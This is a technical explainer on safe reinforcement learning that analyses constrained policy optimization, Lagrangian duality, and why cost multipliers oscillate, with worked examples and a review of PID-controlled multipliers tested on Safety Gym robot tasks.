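For a real network, H is too large to invert. The policy for the four-legged ant robot in the original experiments has about 4,500 parameters, so its H has about 20 million entries. CPO approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ with the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying H by vectors.

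Because of these approximations, the computed step may violate the constraints. CPO therefore checks the candidate policy against the original constraints, without the linear and quadratic approximations, and shortens the step until the policy passes. This *backtracking line search* uses the same batch of data as the rest of the update. It can catch errors from linearization, but not from an unrepresentative batch or a poor cost critic.

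### A fresh multiplier and the same cost critic

Achiam and colleagues stress that CPO computes its multipliers from scratch at each update. Its λ depends only on the latest batch, so it accumulates no error and needs no starting value or step size. In PPO-Lagrangian, λ accumulates past violations and can stay high long after cost has come down.

CPO still needs a cost critic, because the cost advantages determine b. Achiam and colleagues train a separate value network for cost and apply GAE to both reward and cost. For the ant and humanoid robots, they had to lower κ for the cost advantages to 0.5, because at κ = 1 the estimated cost gradient was much too large and the algorithm took unsafe steps. At κ = 0.5, recorded costs more than about ten steps ahead have almost no direct weight, so CPO depends on the critic even more than PPO-Lagrangian does. Kushwaha and colleagues list the need for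 reliable cost estimates as one of CPO's difficulties.

Because CPO recomputes λ at each update, it also doesn't average out noise in the measured cost. In the example, measuring a cost of 25.6 instead of 24.4 raises λ from 0.35 to 1.25, and a cost difference of that size could easily be chance in a batch of a few dozen episodes.

CPO also does not correct a persistent error in its predictions. Suppose it always underestimates the new policy's cost by 0.5. If the limit is 25, each update aims for 25 and lands on 25.5, because CPO keeps no record of earlier misses. A stored multiplier would keep rising until measured cost came down to 25. This may be part of why CPO ended over the cost limit on all four Safety Gym tasks tested in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

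### What does the worst-case bound promise?

Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves the trust-region problem exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon_C = \max_s \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr|$$

In each state, the new policy's actions have an average cost advantage, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value of that average over all states. Under the old policy the average is zero in every state, by the definition of an advantage, so $\epsilon_C$ shrinks as the two policies get closer. At the edge of the hazard, driving across has a cost advantage of 6. If the probability of driving across rises from 0.30 to 0.36, the average in that state rises from 0 to 0.51, so $\epsilon_C$ is at least 0.51.

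The bound comes from the one substitution in CPO's prediction, which uses the old policy's states in place of the new policy's. In any state, the average cost advantage is at most $\epsilon_C$ in absolute value. The two state distributions differ by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average change in action probabilities, which Pinsker's inequality limits to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Multiplying these factors by the 1/(1 − γ) that turns averages into totals gives the second term of the bound.

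With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and $\epsilon_C$ = 1, that term is about 1,400. A typical limit in Safety Gym is 25 unsafe steps per episode, which is less after discounting. If each step costs 0 or 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound would hold even for a robot that never left the hazards. The original experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes the term about 5,600 times $\epsilon_C$, with limits from 0.1 to 10.

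Shrinking the trust region tightens the bound, but δ would have to be about two million times smaller to bring the term down to 1 in this example. Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the limit. If the starting policy is feasible, that update would keep every later policy feasible and never reduce the return. They did not use it because its steps would be too small in practice, so the strict guarantee does not apply to the update they tested.

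The bound shows that violations vanish as the steps shrink. The worst case is measured from d at every update, so a violation at one update doesn't add to the worst case at the next. But the bound limits only expected cost, not the cost of single episodes, and it doesn't cover the recovery steps CPO takes when the problem has no solution. It also assumes exact advantages. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three sources of error in the real algorithm: the limited sample of episodes, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. Kushwaha and colleagues write that CPO ensures that each policy update is safe, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

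The guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which costs matter, and the bound grows with its square:

| γ | approximate horizon | second term of the bound (δ = 0.01, $\epsilon_C$ = 1) | largest possible cost at 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 13 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1,400 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 141,000 | 1,000 |

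One factor of the horizon comes from adding up errors over the episode. The other comes in because a small change in behavior can lead the policy into different states, where it then stays. In long tasks, $\epsilon_C$ may also be larger, since one action can affect more of the later cost.

The corresponding bound for reward has the same problem. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) points out that it degenerates as γ approaches 1, although TRPO and its relatives perform best with γ in that range. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) derives a replacement bound for tasks without a natural end, based on the average reward per step, and *ACPO* (2023) builds a constrained trust-region algorithm for that setting. The evidence that ordinary CPO keeps to the cost limit in practice has to come from experiments.

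### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks with simulated robots. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip through the middle, so it can't complete the circle without leaving the strip. The limit on discounted cost was 5 for a point mass and 10 each for an ant and a simple humanoid. In Gather, the robot earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They trained only the point mass and the ant on Gather. Their limits on discounted cost were 0.1 for the point mass, which allows roughly one bomb in ten episodes, and 0.2 for the ant.

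The main baseline was primal-dual optimization (PDO), which used the same trust-region step as CPO but stored a multiplier and adjusted it by the measured excess cost. Each method ran with five random seeds for the point mass and ten for the other robots. CPO held cost close to the limit in all five experiments, and almost exactly at it in the two with the point mass. PDO usually ended within the limit but strayed from it during training. In Circle, the ant stayed roughly within its limit under PDO until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

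Starting PDO's multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to set. In Circle, the ant incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1 per unit of cost and never learned to earn reward with a penalty of 5.

These results support CPO over a simple stored multiplier, but the comparison was narrow. Achiam and colleagues tried only two step sizes for PDO's multiplier, and better rules for updating it came later. In every experiment except the point mass in Gather, they also added a safety margin by constraining the true cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. The reported curves show this enlarged cost. A separate comparison showed that the margin made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation error, and that CPO came close to satisfying the constraint even without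 it.

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, later ran CPO on three simulated robot tasks, including both of the point-mass tasks. CPO learned faster than their own method but stopped improving once it had met the constraint.

### Projection, first-order and penalty methods

Most of CPO's successors try to avoid its recovery step, its matrix calculations or both.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) presents PCPO, which takes the best trust-region step for reward and then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. PCPO needs no separate recovery step, but the second move can lose reward. In the two-parameter example at a cost of 24.4, PCPO would end at (0.06, 0.06) and gain 0.84, compared with CPO's 0.96.

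Zhang and colleagues' FOCOPS first computes the best new policy without limiting it to policies the network can represent, then trains the network towards it with ordinary gradient steps, so it does not need H. In the practical version, λ is again a stored multiplier adjusted according to the measured excess, so FOCOPS lacks CPO's distinguishing feature, the fresh calculation of λ at each update.

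*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces constrained update projection (CUP). Like PCPO, CUP improves the policy and then projects it, but it uses only ordinary gradient steps and a stored multiplier. It also extends CPO's bounds to advantages estimated with GAE.

Liu and colleagues' interior-point policy optimization (IPO) adds a multiple of log(d − J_C) to PPO's objective. This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost J_C approaches the limit d, so IPO must start from a feasible policy.

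In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Zhang, Shen and colleagues introduce penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O). P3O subtracts a penalty proportional to the predicted cost above the limit, and nothing when the policy is within the limit, so it can start from any policy. They prove that a finite penalty coefficient gives the same solution as the constrained update if the coefficient is at least as large as the correct multiplier, which is unknown in advance.

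## Does the right multiplier give the right policy?

Under fairly mild conditions, the correct multiplier determines the best reward that a feasible policy can earn, and much of the theory of constrained reinforcement learning concerns this result. But the multiplier doesn't always determine a policy that earns that reward, which causes much of the trouble in practice.

### A linear program over visit frequencies

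Altman's linear program describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. With discounting, the frequency is

$$f(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\bigl(p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots\bigr)$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t.

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The expected return is the sum of f(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost is the same expression with c in place of r. Both are linear in f, so the cost limit is a linear constraint on f.

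Not every set of frequencies is possible, because the robot can only act in states that it reaches. Kushwaha and colleagues write this condition as a flow equation for each state:

$$f(s') = \gamma\sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\,P(s'\,|\,s,a) + (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s')$$

Here $f(s')$ is the total frequency of state $s'$ over all actions, $\rho(s')$ is the probability of starting there, and the sum counts arrivals from every state. These equations are linear too. Dividing $f(s,a)$ by $f(s)$ turns a solution back into a policy.

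The change of variables matters because return is not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for passing through two doors in a row. One policy opens both doors and another opens neither, so their average return is 0.5. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that opens each door half the time, so the robot gets through both only a quarter of the time. Averaging their visit frequencies instead gives a policy that opens the first door half the time and always opens the second when it gets there, because only the policy that opens both doors ever reaches the second one. The return is then 0.5.

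The same averaging works for cost. For any mixture of two policies, some single policy has exactly the mixture's expected reward and expected cost.

### Zero duality gap

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to prove that the Lagrangian gives the right value. If the best attainable reward is plotted against the cost limit, the curve is concave, because mixing policies fills in any dent. For a given λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is the height, at the chosen limit d, of the line with slope λ that touches the curve from above. Because the curve is concave, one of these lines touches it exactly at d, and its slope is the correct multiplier.

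The theorem says that

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ L(\pi,\lambda) = \max_{\pi:\,J_C(\pi)\le d} J_R(\pi)$$

The difference between the two sides is the *duality gap*. The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that the policy may use any distribution over actions, and that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

In the two-action example, the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies is max(0, 1 − λ) + 0.3λ. It equals 1 at λ = 0, falls to 0.3 at λ = 1 and rises to 0.6 at λ = 2. The minimum of 0.3 is the reward of the best feasible policy, so the duality gap is zero.

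The result depends on having one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a range of possible transition probabilities where the duality gap is positive. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

A neural network can't represent every policy either. Let ε be the largest total difference in action probabilities, in any state, between a policy and its nearest match in the network's class. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss in the dual value, the left-hand side of the theorem, by

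$$(B_0 + \lambda B)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_0$ and B bound the reward and cost per step, and λ is the correct multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. They state the bound for total return, but the lemma behind it supports it only for average reward per step. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it slips into a dead end, and its network can't push the probability of slipping below 0.5% per step, so ε is 0.01. With γ = 0.99, a perfect policy earns 100 and the network's best policy earns 67. The bound allows a loss of 1 per step, which is all the reward there is. It becomes informative only when ε is well below 1 − γ.

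Even if the dual value is exact, the policy class may contain no feasible policy that achieves it. If the two-action policy has to be deterministic, the dual value is still 0.3, but the best feasible policy earns 0. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that common neural policies are not universal approximators of distributions, since the network usually outputs only a mean and sometimes a variance. A robot with such a policy can't randomize between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, because averaging the two actions would send it straight into the obstacle.

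### Letting the multiplier move slowly

The dual value is convex in λ, so gradient descent can find the correct multiplier if each step uses the best policy for the current λ. Paternain and colleagues analyze an algorithm that trains a policy to within δ of the best Lagrangian value, takes one multiplier step, and repeats. The number of multiplier steps is inversely proportional to the error tolerance, and the final dual value may be off by a further δ plus a term proportional to the multiplier's step size.

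One test of the algorithm used a grid where a short route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each λ, the duality gap effectively vanished. When a single policy-gradient step replaced the shortest-path algorithm, the gap shrank more slowly. Forcing the policy to treat groups of neighboring squares alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn the task.

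Training a policy almost to completion before every multiplier step is expensive. Spoor and colleagues trace the usual shortcut to a 2005 actor-critic algorithm by Vivek Borkar, which updates everything together but moves the multiplier more slowly than the policy and the critic. In the convergence proof that Tessler and colleagues give for the same idea, the step sizes $\eta_\lambda(k)$ for the multiplier and $\eta_\theta(k)$ for the policy must satisfy

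$$\sum_k \eta_\lambda(k)=\sum_k\eta_\theta(k)=\infty,\qquad \sum_k \bigl(\eta_\lambda(k)^2+\eta_\theta(k)^2\bigr)<\infty,\qquad \frac{\eta_\lambda(k)}{\eta_\theta(k)}\to 0$$

For example, the step sizes can be $1/k$ for the multiplier and $1/k^{0.6}$ for the policy. Their sums are infinite, so the updates can move both variables any distance, and the sums of their squares are finite, so sampling noise dies out. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's goes to zero, so λ eventually changes slowly enough for the policy to settle. Each multiplier update then uses a policy that has already adapted to the current λ, as in the slower algorithm.

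Tessler and colleagues prove convergence to a local solution, which may not be the best feasible policy. If their assumption about local minima fails, it may not be feasible at all. Their robot experiments also depart from the proof's step-size conditions. The policy's learning rate is 600 times the multiplier's, but the multiplier's rate shrinks by only a billionth at a time, about 0.1% after a million reductions, so the ratio of the multiplier's rate to the policy's does not approach zero. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a similar result for a different safety constraint but says the conditions may be too strict and ideal for practical problems.

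### The jump at λ = 1

The standard two-timescale argument also requires that the policy converges to a single limit for each fixed λ, and that this limit changes smoothly with λ. In the two-action example, the best policy instead jumps from always taking the risk to never taking it as λ passes 1.

Suppose the policy always responds optimally and the multiplier's step size is 0.1. Taking the risk costs 1, which is 0.7 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.07. Playing safe costs 0, so λ falls by 0.03. Starting from 0.985, training goes like this:

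| iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.985 | 1.055 | 1.025 | 0.995 | 1.065 | 1.035 | 1.005 | 0.975 | 1.045 | 1.015 |
| takes the risk | always | never | never | always | never | never | never | always | never | never |

After the tenth iteration, λ returns to 0.985 and the cycle repeats. The policy takes the risk in three iterations out of ten, so average cost and average reward are both exactly 0.3. But none of the ten policies is right, because three break the limit and the other seven earn nothing. A step size of 0.01 would make the swings in λ ten times smaller, but the policy would still switch completely from one action to the other.

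The average comes out right because λ keeps a running account of violations. Each plain gradient update adds η times the excess cost, and resetting λ to zero can only raise it. After K updates, the average excess is therefore at most

$$\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

If λ rises from 0 to 5 over 1,750 updates with a step size of 0.035, the average measured cost over training is at most 0.08 above the limit. This holds no matter how badly the policy is trained, provided λ stays moderate. The argument does not apply to Adam, which rescales each step, and it does not bound the cost of the final policy.

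One way to use the average is to save every policy and draw one at random for each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the guarantee holds only on average across draws, so a single policy may violate the limit badly. Averaging the saved networks' parameters can't replace the random draw, because the resulting network generally doesn't behave like the average of the policies.

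### Feeding the multiplier to the policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and continue it after training. In the simplest version of their patrol task, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and the rest in a place between them. Choosing evenly between the two available actions in every state solves the problem, but as in the two-action example, the correct multipliers (both 1) give every policy the same score.

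The method adds λ to the policy's inputs. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and trains the policy to maximize the weighted reward for each. Once deployed, the robot starts with λ = 0 and updates it after every fixed number of steps, using what it has just measured. λ tracks how far each region has fallen behind its quota, so the policy can send the robot to the region that is furthest behind.

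The long-run averages provably meet every requirement with probability 1, and expected reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single step's reward can be from its requirement. The proof of both results assumes Slater's condition, an optimal response to every λ, and unbiased measurements between multiplier updates. In a test with four regions and quotas of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the quotas.

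Receiving λ as an input also lets the policy switch behavior immediately, without relearning. In their simpler three-state task, an ordinary method that updated the policy and the multiplier together needed about 8,000 more rollouts to switch after λ had crossed 1. By then λ had overshot, which made the temporary violation larger.

This approach suits a robot that patrols continuously and can measure its own visits. It is less suitable if nobody measures cost after deployment, because λ then can't change. It also allows periods of high cost as long as periods of low cost offset them, which may be acceptable for motor wear but not for injuries. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) gives the policy a related memory, the accumulated constraint use itself, and adds a bounded penalty to the reward as that total changes.

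### Making the last policy converge

The alternative is to smooth out the jump, so that a single policy goes with each λ. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = L(\pi,\lambda) + \tau\Bigl(\mathcal H(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\Bigr)$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ rewards the policy for randomizing, and the λ² term discourages large multipliers, since λ is still chosen to minimize the expression. The parameter τ sets the strength of both.

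In the two-action example, entropy turns the jump into a smooth curve. The best policy for a given λ now takes the risk with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}$$

With τ = 0.08, a multiplier of about 1.068 makes p exactly 30%, so the right multiplier does give the right policy here. An error of 0.01 in λ moves p only to 33% or 27%. With τ = 0.01, p is much more sensitive to λ, and the same error moves it to 54% or 14%.

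A large τ makes λ easier to set but moves the solution away from that of the original problem. Entropy makes the policy random even in states where it should always take the same action. The λ² term makes λ settle where cost exceeds the limit by τλ. In the example, τ = 0.08 gives p = 0.38 instead of 0.30, and τ = 0.01 gives 0.31. The designer can compensate by training with a stricter limit. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable margin makes the last policy fully feasible.

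Their regularized method brings the last policy within ε of the best reward and of the limit after roughly $1/\epsilon^6$ iterations. Leaving constants aside, that is a trillion iterations for an error of 0.01. In their optimistic method, the policy and the multiplier each take a provisional step and use the result to compute the real step. This method converges much faster in theory, but the proof requires every state to be a possible starting state and all optimal policies to visit the states equally often.

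In a small experiment where every method used the same step size, the unregularized method kept oscillating and its last policy violated the constraint. Both new methods ended within the limit, and the optimistic one earned the most reward. A PID-controlled multiplier also avoided oscillation but earned far less reward. This is only weak evidence against PID control, because it comes from one small problem with shared settings.

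Lu and colleagues cut the theoretical count to about $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, or ten million for an error of 0.01, with only one policy update per multiplier update. They also drop the assumption that training can start in every state. Their algorithm ends by fixing λ and training a new policy for it, which works because entropy leaves only one best policy. They test the algorithm only on small problems with finitely many states and leave large control tasks to future work.

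### What carries over to neural networks?

The bound on average excess cost is the result least affected by a biased critic. It remains valid because the multiplier update uses measured costs. But the critic can still steer the policy the wrong way, in which case λ grows without limit and the bound becomes useless.

Guarantees for the last policy are much more sensitive to critic errors. Ding and colleagues' bound on the distance to the solution includes approximation errors divided by τ. Reducing τ brings the regularized problem closer to the original one, but it also magnifies the effect of critic errors on the bound. For a final error of ε, their proof requires squared critic errors of order $\epsilon^8$. Ignoring constants, a final error of 0.1 then requires typical critic errors of about 0.0001. Lu and colleagues require similar accuracy, which deep critics rarely approach. Both proofs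 also cover only policies built from a linear combination of fixed features, so these theorems are better read as reasons to try regularization than as guarantees for PPO.

The policy step is also inexact, though this partly helps. PPO changes probabilities by roughly 20% per iteration, so a policy that takes a risk 1% of the time needs about 25 iterations to take it 99% of the time. The policy passes through the right mixture during those iterations, but the plain method has no mechanism to stop it there.

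How much this matters depends on the task. The best policy changes gradually with λ where the curve of reward against cost bends, so a nearly correct multiplier gives a nearly correct cost. Along a straight stretch, as in the two-action example, a tiny change in λ can move the cost from one end to the other. Spoor and colleagues measured these curves on eight robot tasks and found that their shape varies both between tasks and within a single task.

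Unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, the right policy also depends on where episodes start. Ding and colleagues give an example that amounts to a mix of hard and easy starting states. Taking a risk in a hard state uses up one unit of allowance, and each easy start provides one. If half the episodes start in the hard state, the policy can take the risk every time. If 80% do, it can take the risk only a quarter of the time. A policy that meets its limit in training can therefore break it in deployment just because hard cases become more common.

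Practitioners usually deploy the last checkpoint, while published results are often averages over many checkpoints. Spoor and colleagues report cost over the final 5% of training, which at their batch size covers about 87 successive policies. If the average cost over those policies is 25, the last one could still have a cost of 15 or 40. The last training batch is a poor check on this, because it may contain only about a dozen episodes. If cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 25, the mean of 13 episodes has a standard error of about 7. Running the chosen checkpoint for 400 fresh episodes reduces that to 1.25. The episodes need to be fresh because picking the checkpoint with the lowest training cost favors policies whose training episodes happened to have low costs.

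## Why do multipliers oscillate and overshoot, and what damps them?

Multipliers oscillate because the usual update adds up past violations, so λ lags behind the current cost. While cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, so it peaks just as cost comes back down to the limit. The policy should stop changing at that point, but the large λ pushes cost further down, and the agent gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. λ then falls, but cost doesn't start rising again until λ has dropped below its correct value. λ keeps falling while cost is under the limit, so it is lowest just as cost reaches the limit from below, and cost overshoots again.

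Stooke and colleagues identify the standard multiplier update as *integral control*, in which a controller responds only to the running sum of past errors. A heater controlled this way would be at its highest power when the room reached the right temperature. The multiplier λ typically lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, and they show this lag in a task where a four-legged robot has to press buttons.

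### The two-action example as a pendulum

The example with one safe and one risky action is small enough to solve. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ and takes the risk with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If the policy follows the gradient of the Lagrangian and the multiplier has step size η, then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = (1-\lambda)\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta\,(p-0.3)$$

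One unit of time is one iteration with a policy step size of 1. At the solution, p = 0.3 and λ = 1, so p(1 − p) is 0.21. Let x be a small deviation of θ from its correct value and y a small deviation of λ from 1. A deviation of x changes p by 0.21x, so

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.21\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 0.21\,\eta\,x, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -0.0441\,\eta\,x$$

This is the equation of a pendulum without friction. It swings with frequency 0.21√η, so at η = 0.01 a full cycle takes about 299 time units. If the cost swings between 0.2 and 0.4, the cycle looks like this:

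| time | cost | λ | what is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | λ is rising fastest |
| 75 | 0.30 | 1.05 | cost is at the limit but falling fastest |
| 150 | 0.20 | 1.00 | λ is falling fastest |
| 224 | 0.30 | 0.95 | cost is at the limit but rising fastest |
| 299 | 0.40 | 1.00 | the cycle starts again |

The swings never die out, although the average cost over a cycle is exactly 0.3, the limit. The original equations, without the small-deviation approximation, also give closed loops. If training starts with p = 0.3 and λ = 0, λ climbs to 2, twice its correct value, before falling. Cost can't exceed the limit by more than 0.7, so the climb takes at least 286 time units, and the policy violates the limit throughout. Cost can't be more than 0.3 below the limit, so λ takes at least 667 time units to come back down, and during that time the policy earns less reward than the limit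 allows.

With discrete steps, the order of the updates also matters. If the policy update uses the λ just computed from the latest costs, the oscillations in this example stay the same size. If it uses the previous λ, each oscillation is about 7% larger than the last.

### Where friction comes from

Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr, which treats constrained optimization in general as an oscillator. Writing f for the quantity to minimize, g for the excess over the limit and x for the parameters, they get

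$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \eta\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda\,\nabla^2 g$$

The dots stand for rates of change over training. The matrix A, which measures how strongly the Lagrangian curves as the parameters change, provides the friction. Platt and Barr proved that the system settles at a solution that meets the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning that the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction. In the two-action example, the curvatures of the reward and the cost cancel at λ = 1, so A is zero.

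A small change to the reward shows what curvature does. Let the expected reward be 1.6p − p² instead of p, so that each further bit of risk brings less. The best feasible policy still takes the risk 30% of the time and the correct multiplier is still 1, but the first equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.21\,y - 0.0882\,x$$

The new term removes the oscillation completely at η = 0.01. Oscillation should therefore be worst in tasks where reward rises in a nearly straight line with cost. The shape of this reward-cost curve varies between robot tasks, which probably partly explains why a multiplier step size that works on one task fails on another.

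An entropy bonus also adds curvature. With a weight of 0.08, it damps the example's oscillation as much as a reward with about a fifth of the curvature above. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) regularizes the multiplier instead. It solves a one-variable problem for λ on a frozen batch of episodes and leaves PPO's policy update unchanged.

### Noise, bad starts and step sizes

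Noise in the measured cost can look like oscillation on a plot, but it has no fixed period. Holding λ constant for a while distinguishes the two, because a cycle caused by the multiplier will stop while noise will continue.

The two problems also interact. If each batch contains 13 episodes of the two-action problem, the measured cost has a standard error of about 0.13, which moves λ by about 0.0013 per iteration at η = 0.01. Without damping, the effects of these small errors accumulate. Even if training started from exactly the right values, noise in the measured cost alone would build up a swing of about 0.08 in cost after 1,000 iterations.

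Damping can't correct a systematic error in the cost estimate, because even a steady multiplier then leaves the policy at the wrong cost. In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that reusing data from earlier policies makes cost estimates inaccurate, so the algorithm can misjudge whether the current policy meets the limit.

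A poor starting value for λ causes one long violation or one long period of excessive caution. The effect fades if the system has damping, but without it the initial error sets the size of every later swing. In the example, an initial error of 0.05 in λ makes cost swing by 0.21 × 0.05/√η, or about 0.1 at η = 0.01. Quadrupling η halves both the swing in cost and the period.

A larger step size for λ therefore reduces oscillation in cost, but it also makes λ change more in response to a given cost error, even one that is only noise. The convergence proofs for these methods also require λ to change slowly.

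### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues replace the multiplier update with PID control, a standard method in engineering. After each batch, the algorithm computes the current excess Δ, its running sum I and the latest increase in cost, D:

$$\Delta = J_C - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\ I+\Delta), \qquad D = \max(0,\ J_C - J_C^{\text{previous}})$$

$$\lambda = \max(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,D)$$

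The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the update is essentially the ordinary multiplier update with step size $K_I$.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the previous cost was 30 and the integral I is 100, with proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1. If the new cost is 40, the excess is 15, I rises to 115 and the cost increase D is 10, so λ = 1.5 + 1.15 + 1.0 = 3.65. If the cost then drops to 20, the excess is −5, I falls to 110 and D is 0, so λ falls to 0.6. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 1.15 to 1.10.

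The *proportional* term, $K_P\Delta$, supplies the missing friction. In the two-action example it adds $K_P(p - 0.3)$ to the price, and the small deviations then follow combinations of $e^{st}$, where s solves

$$s^2 + 0.0441\,K_P\,s + 0.0441\,\eta = 0$$

The middle term damps the oscillations. At η = 0.01, a gain of $K_P = 0.25$ makes each swing about 18% as large as the one before. At a gain of about 0.95, the system is *critically damped*, which means it returns to the solution as fast as it can without oscillating. Much larger gains slow the return. With $K_P = 10$, an error in λ takes about 1,000 time units to shrink to a third, compared with about 100 at the critical value.

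A proportional term can't replace the integral term, because it is zero when cost is at the limit. With $K_P = 5$ and no integral term, the multiplier λ in the example reaches 1 only when p is 0.5, so the policy settles well over the limit. The integral term keeps increasing λ until that violation is gone.

The *derivative* term raises λ when cost is climbing, even if cost is still below the limit. In the example, it slows the policy's move towards risk but doesn't remove energy from the swings. If the multiplier starts too low, a gain of 23 would cut the first overshoot by about 29%, and later swings would then stay the same size. This is consistent with the derivation by Stooke and colleagues, in which the derivative term weakens whatever damping the problem already has. They warn that it may be prone to instability. Their term responds only to increases in cost, so it never slows a fall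 in cost.

Resetting a negative integral I to zero is also important. Suppose a cautious initial policy incurs no cost for the first 100 iterations, under a limit of 25. Without the reset, the integral would fall to −2,500. If cost then rose to 35, the integral would take 250 iterations to return to zero, and the integral term would add no penalty during that time.

Some implementations also cap λ. Dai and colleagues observed that a cap stopped FOCOPS from oscillating in one running task, but they add that the cap makes the constraint harder to meet. If the correct multiplier is larger than the cap, the policy won't become feasible however long it trains.

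The proportional and derivative terms pass noise from the latest batch straight into the multiplier, so Stooke and colleagues smooth both. For the proportional term, they use a moving average that gives the latest batch a weight of 5%. If errors in successive batches are independent, this reduces their standard deviation by about 84%, but the average also trails the true cost by roughly 19 iterations. That lag is short compared with a cycle of 299 iterations, but it would be serious for a faster multiplier.

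### The 2020 experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested their method on four Safety Gym tasks, with robots ranging from a simple point to the four-legged, 12-joint Doggo. With the ordinary update, costs oscillated or recovered slowly from overshoot in most Safety Gym environments.

In one task, Doggo had to reach goals among many hazards, with a cost limit of 50. Raising $K_I$ with no proportional term made the swings in cost faster and smaller until they disappeared, as the two-action example predicts, but it also lowered returns. Abrupt changes in the weight on cost may have been the reason. In a separate test where Doggo pressed buttons, with a limit of 200, this weight jumped between its extremes during the first 500 iterations when $K_I = 0.1$. With $K_I = 0.001$ and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady, most of the oscillation disappeared and returns stayed high.

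On all four tasks, a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 also reduced the total violations over the whole of training for integral gains below 0.1, which widens the range of workable settings. In the Doggo goal task, some settings combined high returns with lower total violations than any setting of the ordinary update.

The derivative term removed overshoot in the button task, with or without a proportional term. In two further tests, the researchers raised the cost limit during training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for a car. With derivative control, cost climbed to the new limit more gradually. This could give someone monitoring a robot during training more time to intervene.

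These were the best results on Safety Gym at the time. The evidence for damping is fairly strong, because the ordinary update ran in the same code and each setting in the comparison of gains had four runs. However, the researchers chose the gains by hand and compared their controller mainly with the ordinary update, not with other ways of stabilizing it.

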